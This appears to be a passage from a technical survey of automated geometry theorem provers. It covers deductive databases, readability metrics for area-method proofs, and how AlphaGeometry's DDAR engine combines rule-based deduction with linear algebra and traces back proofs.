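The deductive database (DD) doesn't transform the goal at all. Its rules extend the set of facts in the problem statement, D₀, to a larger set D₁, then to D₂, and so on. Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024), in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, write this as

D₀ ⊂ D₁ ⊂ … ⊂ Dₖ

where Dₖ is the fixpoint, a set to which the rules can add nothing new. The process has to stop, because a finite number of points and predicates allows only a finite number of facts. To save time, the program keeps a list of new facts and, for each one, looks only for rules that can use it. If the goal is in the fixpoint, the program has proved it.

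Teles and colleagues illustrate this with the theorem that opposite sides of a parallelogram ABCD are equal. They wrote out by hand the chain of facts that a prover would find:

1. AB is parallel to CD, and AD is parallel to BC, by the definition of a parallelogram.
2. The diagonal AC makes equal angles with each pair of parallel lines.
3. Triangles ABC and CDA have two equal angles, so they are similar, provided that A, B and C do not lie on one line.
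4. They share the side AC, so they are congruent.
5. Hence AB = CD and BC = DA.

A real prover would derive many other facts before reaching the fixpoint, and would find this chain by working backwards from the goal. Its proof would also contain trivial steps that only reorder the letters. Still, each step is a statement about the figure, with a reason that has a name in school textbooks. The reader has no long expressions to keep track of, because the rules never produce any.

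The weakness of DD is that it proves only what its rules can reach. A goal outside the fixpoint may still be true, and some simple facts are beyond it. None of the provers that Quaresma and Santos tried could give a formal proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180°, since their methods did not deal with sums of angles. (AlphaGeometry's engine adds linear equations for relations of this sort.)

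The program JGEX, the successor to Geometry Expert (GEX), contains all these methods and Wu's method. Zheng Ye wrote most of the code, working with Chou and Gao. JGEX lets the user draw a figure, drag its points and ask for a proof. For a proof from the database, it prints the steps in words and links them to the figure with colours and blinking lines. This puts JGEX on the top level of the five-level scale that Baeta and Quaresma use, because that level requires both natural language and a visual presentation.

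The code became open source in 2016, and Kovács and Vujic have since changed the output so that each fact appears above the facts that support it. Their example is part of the nine-point circle theorem. In triangle ABC, let E, F and G be the midpoints of AB, BC and CA, and let D be the foot of the altitude from A. The goal is to show that D, E, F and G lie on one circle. The printed proof has 14 numbered facts, and its main argument is as follows:

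- A line between two midpoints is half as long as the third side, so triangles AEG and EBF have equal sides and are congruent.
- The angle at D is a right angle, so D is as far from E as A is, and also as far from G as A is. Triangles AEG and DEG are therefore congruent.
- Hence triangles DEG and EBF are congruent, angle DGE equals angle DFE, and the four points lie on one circle.

Someone who knows school geometry can follow this and see where the right angle matters. Angle DFE must be a directed angle here, because D may lie on either side of F. Kovács and Vujic suggest that proofs with many steps would suit gifted pupils preparing for contests more than they would suit most students. Several trainee teachers who tried the program also had trouble finding many of its features.

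Readable steps also make mistakes easier to find. Quaresma and Santos gave the rules of the deductive database to Prover9, a general-purpose theorem prover, and used it to prove the theorem about the midpoints of a quadrilateral. It returned a seven-line proof, which they call short and readable for people with special training. One line states that a certain point is the midpoint of every pair of points, and another that any two lines are parallel. In the printed conjecture, "for all A, B, C and D" applies only to the hypotheses, so Prover9 started from the assumption that a single point E was the midpoint of every segment in the plane. It could derive almost anything from that, and the statement it proved was different from the theorem and useless. Someone who knows the notation can find this error in a few minutes, but a remainder of 0 at the end of an elimination would not have revealed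 it.

### Attempts to measure readability

Chou, Gao and Zhang also proposed a numerical test for area-method proofs. As Quaresma and Graziani report it, the test uses two counts: the number of terms in the largest expression in the proof, and the number of elimination lemmas that the proof applies. A proof is readable if it meets any one of three conditions:

- the largest expression has at most 5 terms
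- the proof uses at most 10 lemmas
- the largest expression has at most 10 terms and the proof uses at most 20 lemmas

The proof of Ceva's theorem, with one term and three lemmas, easily meets the conditions for readability. In the inventors' collection, 66.9 per cent of the proofs had no expression of more than 5 terms, so at least two thirds count as readable. But the conditions are generous enough that, taken literally, they allow a proof with five lemmas and an expression of a thousand terms. The inventors also chose the limits after seeing their program's output.

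The de Bruijn factor, a more general measure, is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of an ordinary written proof of the same theorem. Both files are usually compressed first so that spacing and long symbol names matter less. The factor was originally meant to measure the effort of translating mathematics into a form that a computer can check. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) gives 4 as a typical value and describes 10 as not unusual, though the factor for its own formalisation is below 1. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) calls the factor "highly inexact", because mathematicians vary so widely in how much detail they write down.

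Quaresma and Graziani apply it to machine proofs in geometry and treat anything below 2 as readable. For Ceva's theorem they compare a written proof of 125 KB with a GCLC proof of 137 KB, a ratio of 1.09. These files are very large for proofs of a few pages, and compression shrinks each by only 1 KB, so the ratio probably reflects the file format more than the mathematics. A more serious problem is that the ratio does not measure whether the lines have any geometric meaning. Quaresma and Graziani expect that GCLC's proofs by Wu's method and Gröbner bases could also count as readable by this measure.

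Their own proposal builds on geometrography, Émile Lemoine's system for rating ruler-and-compass constructions by counting elementary operations. They assign a cost to everything in an area-method proof. A simplification costs 1. A lemma costs as much as its own proof the first time it appears, and much less after that, since the reader then only has to match it to a new part of the figure. In the proof of Ceva's theorem, for instance, one lemma costs 84 at first and 14 later. The score is

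(C − T) × (H + L)

where C is the total cost, T the number of steps, H the number of different very difficult steps and L the number of different lemmas. Ceva's theorem gets (220 − 32) × (0 + 3) = 564.

Quaresma and Graziani scored 71 area-method proofs from an online collection and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into three classes. Scores up to 48,000 count as high readability, scores up to 135,000 as medium, and anything above that as low. They then compared the result with the other measures on three theorems:

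| Theorem | Steps in the proof | De Bruijn factor | New score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceva's theorem | 32 | 1.6 | 564 | High |
| The perpendicular bisectors of a triangle meet in one point | 591 | 37.63 | 127,408 | Medium |
| Distances from the corners of a triangle to a line through its centroid | 4,119 | 47.31 | 269,790 | Low |

(The factor of 1.6 for Ceva's theorem does not match the 1.09 calculated earlier in the paper, but both are below 2.) By all three measures, Ceva's proof is easy to read and the other two are difficult. With only three theorems of such different lengths, almost any measure would have given the same result.

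The proof in the second row has medium readability, but a person can prove the same theorem in one sentence. A point on the perpendicular bisectors of AB and BC is equally far from A, B and C, so it also lies on the perpendicular bisector of CA. A proof can be rated medium and still be hundreds of steps longer than necessary, because the class boundaries come from comparing area-method proofs with one another. Simple steps also don't affect the formula's result, since each adds 1 to both C and T and the two cancel, yet they made up most of GCLC's four-page proof for the parallelogram.

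Quaresma and Graziani acknowledge that nobody had tested any of the three measures on readers, and they were planning an experiment with mathematicians, computer scientists, education researchers and students. *Towards a Geometry Automated Provers Competition* (2020) calls measuring readability an open research problem and suggests that a competition could begin with a yes-or-no criterion of whether the prover gives a readable geometric proof.

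### Readable for whom?

Researchers disagree about whether area-method proofs are readable. Chou, Gao and Zhang call them readable, and Janičić and colleagues agree that a mathematician can easily understand them. Narboux, in *A Decision Procedure for Geometry in Coq*, repeats the claim but puts "readable" in quotation marks. Font, Richard and colleagues (2020) reject it in *Automating the Generation of High School Geometry Proofs using Prolog*, writing that systems based on the area method, the full-angle method or coordinates "seldom provide readable proofs". They class the area method as algebraic, as do Chervonyi and colleagues, who describe algebraic methods as bashing.

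This is partly a disagreement about how to classify a method, which need not affect the proofs. The area method can reasonably be called algebraic because it manipulates expressions until the two sides agree. But its expressions have a geometric meaning, which is enough to make its proof of Ceva's theorem easy to follow.

Many of the other differences come from who is meant to read the proofs. Janičić and colleagues intend theirs for mathematicians. Quaresma and Santos, who write about schools, say that GCLC's proofs are readable only "by experts", because the area method starts from axioms that schools do not use. Font and colleagues need proofs for their school tutor, QED-Tutrix. To build it, they went through 18 Quebec textbooks and extracted 1,382 properties and definitions that a student might use.

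Font and colleagues object that machine proofs are far from what a student would write. This is a stricter standard than readability in the usual sense, and QED-Tutrix needs it. When a student gets stuck, the program has to recognise which proof the student is attempting and suggest the next step, which it can do only if it already has that proof. Even if the student could follow every line of a proof in signed areas, that proof would match nothing the student had written.

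That standard depends on what schools teach. According to Chou, Gao and Zhang, the properties of signed areas that their method uses had already been studied extensively for use in geometry teaching. Students taught that way might well write proofs like the one of Ceva's theorem.

The longest proofs, however, are hard for any reader. A mathematician would not willingly read 4,119 steps about a line through the centroid, and knowing the lemmas would not help much. The inventors' claim is most convincing for the short proofs in their collection, and the criticism from Font and colleagues for proofs that run to hundreds of steps. Without tests on readers, there is no good way to tell which kind is typical.

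The deductive database is easier to adapt to its readers. Teles and colleagues propose keeping its search procedure but adding rules that twelve-year-olds in Portugal learn at school, such as the definition of a rectangle, so that the proofs use steps the students already know. The area method would be much harder to change in this way, because its elimination lemmas have to cover every construction and every quantity. If one were missing, the program could be left with a point it couldn't eliminate.

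## AlphaGeometry's deduction engine: its statements, rules and linear algebra

AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, DDAR, combines a deductive database with algebraic reasoning (AR), which can add angles and multiply ratios. DDAR makes every deduction in AlphaGeometry's proofs, so what a reader sees in them depends on which statements DDAR can express and how it derives one from another.

### Nine kinds of statement

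A statement in DDAR is a predicate followed by a list of points. For example, "cyclic a b c d" means that A, B, C and D lie on one circle. Only points have names, so a line is written as two of its points and an angle as two lines. Chervonyi and colleagues list nine predicates for the first AlphaGeometry. The last column of the table gives the equation each statement supplies to AR, where s(AB) is the direction of line AB.

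| Predicate | Meaning | Equation for AR |
|---|---|---|
| para | AB is parallel to CD | s(AB) = s(CD) |
| perp | AB is perpendicular to CD | s(CD) = s(AB) + 90° |
| eqangle | The angle between AB and CD equals the angle between EF and GH | s(AB) − s(CD) = s(EF) − s(GH) |
| aconst | The angle between AB and CD is x | s(CD) = s(AB) + x |
| cong | AB = CD | log AB = log CD |
| eqratio | AB/CD = EF/GH | log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH |
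| rconst | AB/CD = y | log AB − log CD = log y |
| coll | A, B and C lie on one line | None: AB and AC become the same line |
| cyclic | A, B, C and D lie on one circle | None |

Every line of a DDAR proof must take one of these forms, so it cannot contain a polynomial, the coordinates of a point or the area of a triangle, even if the program uses them internally. The longest statements equate two angles or two ratios and involve eight points.

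The number nine is a slight simplification. *Newclid* (Sicca, Xia and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the engine to make it easier to use, and found that the two predicates with constants hardly worked in the original program. The rules also use a few extra terms, such as "midpoint" and "similar triangles", but these are only abbreviations. For example, "M is the midpoint of AB" means that A, B and M lie on one line and MA = MB.

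DDAR uses coordinates only for a drawing. Before it starts, it places the points at random positions that fit the problem. It then uses the drawing to check conditions such as "A, B and C do not lie on one line". The drawing can also hold information that the statements lack. For example, the incentre of a triangle is the centre of the circle that touches all three sides from inside, and DDAR turns it into two statements about equal angles. The excentres, whose circles touch the triangle from outside, satisfy the same kind of statements, and only the drawing distinguishes them from the incentre.

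### The rules

Trinh and colleagues write the rules of the database as definite Horn clauses, which have the form

Q(x) ← P₁(x), …, Pₖ(x)

Here x is a list of points, and Q and the P's are predicates. The rule means that Q holds whenever P₁ to Pₖ all hold. Examples from the list that Sicca and colleagues published are:

- If A, B, P and Q lie on one circle, then ∠[PA, PB] = ∠[QA, QB].
- If ∠[PA, PB] = ∠[QA, QB], and the four points do not lie on one line, then they lie on one circle.
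- If E is the midpoint of AB and F is the midpoint of AC, then EF is parallel to BC.

A definite Horn clause has exactly one conclusion and no "or" in it, so a proof built from such rules never splits into cases. The rules also don't allow proof by contradiction, which starts by assuming that the goal is false. Readers therefore don't have to keep a temporary assumption in mind, and can take each line as a claim about the figure.

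The original program had 43 rules, according to the online documentation by LMCRC, the Huawei research centre behind Newclid. The program did not apply all of them as written. Trinh and colleagues stored the facts in a graph that makes some inferences automatic, for example that a = c if a = b and b = c. The program writes these inferences out only in the final proof. In one test, LMCRC found that built-in functions had also replaced the rule that two lines perpendicular to the same line are parallel.

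It is not obvious which theorems should be rules. Sicca and colleagues added six well-known ones, including Pappus's theorem and the altitude theorem. This shortened some proofs but did not lead to a solution of any new problem from IMO-AG-30. Two much simpler facts about the centres of circles were more useful. One is that a point equally far from three points of a circle is equally far from every other point of that circle. With these two facts and four extra points added by hand, Newclid proved the six-point problem from the 2008 IMO, which Wu's method had proved only by elimination. The original rules failed even with the same four points. The new proof has more than 100 steps, but each is a statement about angles, lengths, lines or circles.

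### Angles and ratios as linear equations

AR describes each line by its direction s(AB), the angle between line AB and a fixed horizontal line, counted modulo 180 degrees. An angle is then the difference between two directions. Trinh and colleagues write the equality ∠ABC = ∠XYZ as

s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ)

The individual directions depend on how the figure is turned on the page, but their differences do not.

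Many small facts about angles follow from adding such equations. Suppose CD is perpendicular to AB, and EF is perpendicular to CD. Then s(EF) = s(AB) + 90° + 90°. Since 180° counts as zero, s(EF) = s(AB), so EF is parallel to AB. Addition also gives the sum of the angles of a triangle, which the provers that Quaresma and Santos tried could not handle. Measured in the same direction of rotation, the angles at A, B and C are s(AC) − s(AB), s(AB) − s(BC) and s(BC) − s(AC). These add up to zero, so the sum of the angles is a multiple of 180°.

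Ratios need one more idea. The logarithm of a quotient is the difference of the logarithms, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes

log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH

This is a linear equation in the logarithms of four lengths, so multiplying two ratios amounts to adding two equations. AR treats distances in a separate, third set of equations, where each unknown is the position of a point on a line and the length of a segment is the difference between two positions. Sicca and colleagues found that the program used this third set only to record equal lengths, and they merged it with the equations in logarithms.

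AR looks for consequences by Gaussian elimination, a systematic version of the school method for simultaneous equations. It adds multiples of the equations to one another until it has expressed as many unknowns as possible in terms of the rest. Trinh and colleagues give an example with five unknowns:

- a − b = b − c
- d − c = a − d
- b − c = c − e

Elimination turns these into:

- a = 1.5d − 0.5e
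- b = d
- c = 0.5d + 0.5e

Suppose the unknowns are logarithms of lengths. The first input then means that the ratio of the first length to the second equals the ratio of the second to the third, so the product of the first and third lengths is the square of the second. By the second input, the same product is also the square of the fourth length. The second and fourth lengths are therefore equal, which is the result b = d. This derivation does not use the third input.

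After the elimination, AR looks for equations among the unknowns of the forms x₁ = x₂, x₁ − x₂ = x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₂ = x₃ − x₄. Each is a statement about parallel lines, equal lengths, equal angles or equal ratios. The result b = d has one of these forms, but a = 1.5d − 0.5e does not, so AR does not output it as a statement. To include right angles and fixed ratios, AR also treats π and 1 as unknowns in every set of equations.

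The same calculation needs more care with directions. Since 180° counts as zero, 2b = 2d allows either b = d or b = d + 90°. (Two crossing lines have two bisectors, at right angles to each other.) A check against the drawing can exclude one of these possibilities, and Trinh and colleagues write that their environment verifies each proof step numerically as well as logically. LMCRC still found a mistake in one proof and attributed it to a wrongly defined function in AR.

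### Why this algebra stays readable

Wu's method and AR both eliminate unknowns from equations, so AlphaGeometry does algebra too. They differ in the kind of equation they use and in what the unknowns stand for.

Pseudo-division multiplies polynomials by one another, which is how a remainder can reach 16,172 terms. AR only multiplies equations by numbers and adds them, so the result is always another linear equation, with at most one term per unknown, plus a constant. In a figure with seven lines, for example, an equation between directions can contain at most seven of them.

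AR's results are also about quantities that students already use. The direction of a single line may be unfamiliar, but AR passes on only those equations between directions that a student would read as equal angles, parallel lines or right angles. Its equations between logarithms become equal lengths or equal ratios. Contestants call such arguments angle chasing and ratio chasing. A student can check an AR step by adding up the angles, without knowing Gaussian elimination.

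However, linear equations cannot express everything in school geometry. Pythagoras' theorem, AB² + BC² = AC², adds squares of lengths, so it is not linear in the lengths or in their logarithms. Sicca and colleagues point out that AlphaGeometry could not use the theorem, although every IMO contestant can. Newclid can use it only to compute the third side of a right-angled triangle from the numerical lengths of the other two.

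AR also depends on the rules. It keeps its equations for angles separate from its equations for lengths, so elimination alone can never derive a length from an angle. Doing so requires a rule, such as the one that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. DDAR therefore alternates between the database and AR. It turns every new fact from the database that AR can use into an equation, adds every useful consequence that AR derives to the database, and stops when neither component can add anything. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

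### The altitude theorem by angle chasing

The altitude theorem, which had a one-line proof in coordinates, shows how the components work together. In triangle ABC, let E on AC be the foot of the altitude from B, and let F on AB be the foot of the altitude from C. BE and CF meet at H. The goal is to show that AH is perpendicular to BC.

1. The angles AEH and AFH are both right angles, because BE is perpendicular to AC and CF is perpendicular to AB. AR finds that they are equal.
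2. Equal angles above the same segment AH mean that A, H, E and F lie on one circle. This is one of the rules of the database.
3. The angles BEC and BFC are right angles too, so B, C, E and F lie on one circle.
4. On the circle through A, H, E and F, the points A and E see the segment FH under the same angle. Since F is on AB and H is on BE, this gives s(AH) − s(AB) = s(BE) − s(EF).
5. On the other circle, E and C see the segment BF under the same angle, which gives s(BE) − s(EF) = s(BC) − s(CF).
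6. AR combines these equations into s(AH) − s(AB) = s(BC) − s(CF), or s(AH) − s(BC) = s(AB) − s(CF). The right-hand side is 90°, because AB is perpendicular to CF. So AH is perpendicular to BC.

In words, the angle between AH and AB equals the angle between BC and CF, because the two circles make both equal to the angle between BE and EF. Since AB and CF are perpendicular, so are AH and BC. (If the triangle has a right angle, some of the points coincide and the argument does not apply, but the theorem is then obvious, since all three altitudes pass through the corner with the right angle.)

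This proof and the one in coordinates both finish by adding equations until most terms cancel. The coordinate proof is shorter, but in this proof the terms that cancel are the directions of lines in the figure, and every intermediate equation relates two angles. Because the angles are directed, the same six steps work whether or not the triangle has an obtuse angle.

The proof could be even shorter with Newclid's larger set of rules, which includes the theorem itself. This one-step proof would be easy to check but would not explain why the theorem is true.

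### What AlphaGeometry2 changed

For AlphaGeometry2, Chervonyi and colleagues removed the explicit rules about angles and distances, such as those for parallel and perpendicular lines, because AR reaches the same conclusions by itself. A proof may therefore need fewer small steps. For instance, the rule about two lines perpendicular to a third no longer needs its own line when it is only part of a longer angle calculation. But a single step can now combine more facts, so the reader has more adding to do.

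The new engine also searches differently for similar triangles and for four points on a circle. The old engine tried to fit each rule to every combination of points. In the worst case, its search for similar triangles grew with the eighth power of the number of points, which is about 26 billion combinations for 20 points. The new engine goes through all triples of points, labels each triangle by its shape, and reports two triangles as similar when their labels match. Programmers call this hashing. With 20 points, there are only 1,140 triangles to label.

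For circles, the label consists of a segment AB and the angle AXB at a third point X. AR first puts the angle into a standard form, so equal angles get equal labels. In the altitude theorem, E and F would both get the label "AH, 90°", which shows that A, H, E and F lie on one circle. The proof would read the same, since the printed reason is still that two angles are equal.

Chervonyi and colleagues also rewrote the Gaussian elimination in C++, a faster programming language. On 25 IMO problems that DDAR cannot solve without auxiliary points, the average time fell from about 1,180 seconds with the old engine to 3.4 seconds with the new one. The faster engine lets AlphaGeometry2 try many more auxiliary points in the same time, but it doesn't change how a proof reads.

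**New kinds of statement.** Other changes are visible on the page. AlphaGeometry2 can answer questions such as "find the angle between AB and CD", and it has three predicates for general linear equations between angles, between lengths and between logarithms of lengths. The one for angles has the form

t₁·s(A₁B₁) + t₂·s(A₂B₂) + … + tₙ·s(AₙBₙ) + y = 0

where the t's and y are constants. This is simply an equation of the kind that AR had always used internally.

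Such statements are necessary for problems like Problem 3 of the 2014 IMO, which contains the condition ∠CHS − ∠CSB = 90°. This condition involves four directions and a constant, but the old predicate for equal angles cannot include a constant, and the one for a fixed angle allows only two lines. Ceva's theorem equates a product of three ratios to 1, which none of the nine predicates can express but the new one for logarithms can. A reader may have to keep track of more terms in these equations than in an equality between two angles, but the equations are still linear, and each term is still the direction of a line or the length of a segment in the figure.

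**Moving points.** AlphaGeometry2 can also state that a point stays on a fixed line or circle while another point moves. For example, if A, B and C are fixed and X moves along line BC, then the midpoint M of AX also moves along a fixed line. To prove this, it is enough to construct the midpoints D of AB and E of AC, which are fixed, and show that M lies on line DE. It does because DM and DE are both parallel to BC.

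To generate training examples for theorems about moving points, AlphaGeometry2 records which points control the movement of which others. It then looks for three collinear points, one of which moves independently of the other two, and treats the two fixed points as auxiliary. The proofs still consist of the usual steps about a stationary figure.

**Checks on the drawing.** A rule for similar triangles may require both triangles to have their corners in the same rotational order. In the first AlphaGeometry, the functions that matched rules to points made this check, and the proofs did not show it. Sicca and colleagues describe a problem this could cause in the published proof for Problem 2 of the 2009 IMO, which uses an auxiliary point D where two circles meet. The circles meet twice, and the program had picked one of the two points at random. If D were the other point, two of the printed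 steps would be false, but the proof does not indicate that the choice matters.

AlphaGeometry2 prints such conditions as separate statements. Its new predicates express that two triangles have the same orientation, that two points are distinct, or that one segment is shorter than another. The congruence rule for two sides and an angle not between them requires the length comparison, because without it two different triangles can have the same given sides and angle. These statements make a proof longer and a little more pedantic, but they show where it depends on the drawing, much as the non-degeneracy conditions do in Wu's method.

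They may also extend what the engine can prove. Problem 6 of the 2008 IMO is about the point where two particular common tangents of two circles meet. The circles have four common tangents, which meet at six points, and the claim is true for only one of them. According to Sicca and colleagues, the first AlphaGeometry had no statement that could distinguish this point from the others, so any proof it wrote would have applied equally to the five points for which the claim is false. AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, including this one.

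**Two names for one point.** The first AlphaGeometry rejected any figure in which two points had the same position. AlphaGeometry2 allows this and can prove that two points coincide. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and we want to show that X lies on a circle ω. This can be difficult because little may be known about X. We can instead define X′ as a point where a meets ω and prove that X′ lies on b. Two different lines meet at only one point, so X′ = X, and X lies on ω.

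This helps because X′ is on the circle from the start, so all the rules about angles in a circle apply to it. Contestants use this argument too. Sicca and colleagues mention a published solution to Problem 6 of the 2011 IMO that defines a new point and shows it is the same as the one in the question. They give its use of coinciding points as a reason the first AlphaGeometry could not handle it. AlphaGeometry2 solved this problem, though a larger search and a stronger language model may have contributed as much as the new rule. Readers have to remember for part of the proof that X and X′ might be different, but the idea takes only a sentence to explain.

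### What the engine leaves out

Many standard olympiad techniques are missing from both versions. Trinh and colleagues note that specialised geometry languages cannot express proofs with complex numbers, which represent each point of the plane by a single number. Chervonyi and colleagues list three more techniques that AlphaGeometry2 lacks:

- Inversion in a circle with centre O and radius r, which moves each point P along the ray from O to the point P′ with OP · OP′ = r². It turns circles through O into straight lines.
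- Projective methods, which rely on properties that survive when one projects a figure from a point onto another line or plane.
- The radical axis of two circles, a line whose points outside the circles have tangents of equal length to both.

DDAR can express some ideas that it has no rules for. The equation OP · OP′ = r² can be written as an equality between two ratios, OP/r = r/OP′, so DDAR can describe the image of a single point under inversion. But it has no rule that inversion maps a circle through O to a line, and would have to derive this from similar triangles in every proof that uses it. The radical axis is harder to include because its usual definition compares OP² − r² for two circles, and a difference of squares is not linear.

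Two of the IMO problems that AlphaGeometry2 attempted but failed to solve, Problem 6 from 2018 and Problem 6 from 2023, involve techniques of this kind. Chervonyi and colleagues think that both could in principle be solved without them, though the proofs would be longer and need more auxiliary points. Another six problems cannot be expressed in AlphaGeometry2's language because they contain inequalities or a variable number of points.

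Apart from complex numbers, these techniques do not use coordinate calculations, and a contestant who knows inversion can read a proof that uses it as easily as one about similar triangles. So DDAR covers only part of readable geometry. Its designers chose a small set of facts that a program could search exhaustively, and students happen to learn those facts early.

### Is geometry mostly algebra?

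Chervonyi and colleagues also trained language models that received a picture of the figure as well as the problem's text. Adding the picture did not help these models solve more IMO problems when they were used alone. One explanation they offer is that "the core of geometry problem-solving lies in algebraic reasoning" rather than geometric reasoning. They note that many contestants can reliably solve even very hard problems with complex numbers, barycentric coordinates or trigonometry, and conclude that diagrams are not critical.

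This remark seems to conflict with the usual description of AlphaGeometry as a synthetic prover because "algebraic" covers two different activities here. The contestants calculate with products and powers of coordinates or trigonometric functions, which AR cannot do. The contestants' success is good evidence that people can solve geometry problems without relying on a picture, but weak evidence about the linear equations in DDAR.

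In the first AlphaGeometry, adding linear algebra (AR) to the deductive database doubled the number of IMO-AG-30 problems solved, but AR still needs the geometric rules. In the altitude theorem, AR starts with the directions of the altitudes BE and CF and of the sides they are perpendicular to. None of its equations contains the direction of AH, so elimination cannot show that AH is perpendicular to BC. The missing equation comes from the circle through A, H, E and F, and finding that circle takes a geometric rule.

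Problem G7 from the 2009 IMO shortlist, a list of candidate problems for the contest, suggests that linear equations can sometimes replace other kinds of algebra. The problem is to prove that a triangle is equilateral if three points constructed from it form an equilateral triangle. As far as Chervonyi and colleagues know, people had solved it only with complex numbers, trigonometry or a proof by contradiction using inequalities. AlphaGeometry2 found a proof by angle and ratio chasing alone, but it had to add 13 points to the figure first.

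## How a deduction graph becomes a written proof

DDAR derives every fact it can reach, and most of them are irrelevant to the goal. In the altitude theorem, for example, the circle through B, C, E and F also makes triangles AEF and ABC similar, but the proof that AH is perpendicular to BC doesn't need this. A printout of every derived fact would be correct but almost impossible to follow, so the program has to select the few that the proof uses.

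### Tracing the goal back to the premises

Whenever the engine derives a fact, it records the facts it used as the new fact's parents. These records form a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows lead from each statement to its parents and never form a loop. Traceback begins at the goal N, collects its parents, then their parents, and stops when only premises are left. Trinh and colleagues write the result as (P, N, G(N)), where P is the set of premises traceback reached and G(N) is the part of the graph it visited.

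In the altitude theorem, the goal has three parents: an equation between angles from each of the two circles, and the fact that CF is perpendicular to AB. Traceback follows the equations back to the circles, the circles back to right angles, and the right angles back to the premises. It never visits the similar triangles AEF and ABC. Because the graph has no loops, the program can print the remaining facts with each one after its parents, and a circular step like the one in the wiki solution to the 2014 problem cannot occur.

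Traceback also produced AlphaGeometry's training data. Trinh and colleagues ran the engine on random figures and traced back each fact it derived to get a theorem and its proof. Some of these proofs use points that aren't needed to state the theorem. The altitude theorem, for example, mentions only A, B, C and H, so the points E and F in its proof are auxiliary. The language model learns to propose such points. About 9 million of the 100 million training proofs had at least one auxiliary point.

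### Choosing between derivations

A fact often follows from other facts in several ways, and traceback has to select one. For each step, Trinh and colleagues look for the smallest set of parent facts that is enough to derive the new fact.

The shortest justification is easy to find for equalities. Suppose the engine has found that a = b, b = c, c = d and a = d. It could justify a = d by going through b and c, but the direct link is shorter. The program finds the shortest chain by breadth-first search, which tries everything one link away from a, then everything two links away, and so on.

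A detour can add a line or two to a proof and, worse, bring in a point that the proof doesn't need. For example, given a triangle with AB = AC, the language model might add a point E with AE = AB. Then AE = AC as well, and a proof could derive AB = AC from these two equalities even though it was already a premise. E would look like a useful auxiliary point. Trinh and colleagues say they extract minimal premises to avoid this kind of detour.

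Lines and circles are harder because each fact involves three or four points. If A, B and D lie on one line, and so do A, D and E, then all four points lie on the same line, because the two facts share two different points. Two facts about circles have to share three. To show that A, B and E lie on one line, the program needs a set of facts that overlap in this way, and it may have many to choose from. If the engine has also found that A, B, C lie on one line, and so do B, C, D and C, D, E, these three facts would work too, but the two facts about A, B, D and A, D, E are enough.

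Trinh and colleagues note that finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They relate it to the vertex cover problem, a hard problem that asks for the fewest nodes in a network that together touch every link. Checking every subset quickly becomes impractical, since 30 facts have more than a billion subsets. The program instead uses a greedy algorithm, which makes the choice that looks best at each stage and never revises it. The proof may therefore cite a fact or two more than necessary, but it is still correct.

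### Finding the equations behind an algebraic step

Gaussian elimination combines equations from all over the figure, so a result of AR may have passed through many equations that it doesn't depend on. To find out which ones are sufficient, Trinh and colleagues solve an integer program, a problem of minimising a linear expression in whole numbers under linear constraints. Let A be the matrix with one row for each input equation and one column for each unknown, and let b be the list of coefficients of the equation to justify. The program looks for non-negative whole numbers xᵢ and yᵢ that

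minimise Σ(xᵢ + yᵢ) subject to Aᵀ(x − y) = b

Here xᵢ is the number of times to add equation i, and yᵢ is the number of times to subtract it. The constraint requires the combination to equal the target exactly. Every equation with a nonzero xᵢ − yᵢ becomes a parent of the new fact.

As a small example, the table shows the coefficients of four equations that AR has at the last step of the altitude theorem's proof, with the goal in the bottom row.

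| Source of the equation | s(AH) | s(AB) | s(BE) | s(EF) | s(BC) | s(CF) | s(AC) | 90° | xᵢ − yᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle through A, H, E, F | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circle through B, C, E, F | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AB is perpendicular to CF | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| BE is perpendicular to AC | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
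| Goal: AH is perpendicular to BC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | |

Adding the first three equations gives the goal, with a total weight of 3. The fourth equation has weight zero, so the printed step does not cite it.

The formula minimises the number of additions and subtractions, not the number of different equations, though both are 3 in the example. Using one equation three times gives a higher total than using two equations once each.

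The restriction to whole numbers can also cause trouble. In the earlier example with five unknowns, b = d followed from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d. Adding these two equations gives 2b = 2d, so deriving b = d takes half of each, and the formula as written has no solution. Making 2b = 2d the target avoids this. The final halving is harmless if the unknowns are logarithms of lengths, but if they are directions, it again needs a check against the drawing.

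### Removing auxiliary points

A small set of parents at every step doesn't guarantee a short proof. For example, deriving a statement from one parent that took twenty steps to prove would make the proof longer than deriving it from two premises. Trinh and colleagues therefore add a second procedure, pruning, which works on the proof as a whole. After a successful search, the program discards a subset of the auxiliary points, reruns the engine on the smaller figure and checks whether it still reaches the goal. It does this for every subset and keeps the smallest proof it finds.

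This takes at most seven reruns for the three auxiliary points in Problem 3 from 2015, but would take up to 8,191 for the 13 in AlphaGeometry2's proof of Problem G7.

To generate training data, the program has to prune whole random figures, and AlphaGeometry2's figures are up to twice as large as before. Chervonyi and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search used for this pruning with a greedy one. The new procedure checks each point once and drops it if the proof doesn't need it, so a figure with 20 points takes 20 checks instead of about a million. It starts with points that no other point depends on, because removing the midpoint of BC, for example, would also remove anything constructed from that midpoint.

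The greedy procedure guarantees only that no remaining auxiliary point is superfluous, not that the set is the smallest possible. Suppose a theorem has one proof that needs only the point D and another that needs both E and F. If the program tries to drop D first, it succeeds, and it can then drop neither E nor F, so it keeps two points when one would have been enough.

Traceback and pruning both optimise for short proofs. Trinh and colleagues introduced pruning because many of their synthetic proofs contained auxiliary points barely relevant to the argument. Readers also benefit, because they have fewer steps to check and a figure with fewer points is easier to take in. It is debatable whether this rewards readability, since pruning would also select a short proof with an obscure step over a longer, clearer one.

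### An unused premise in a 2004 problem

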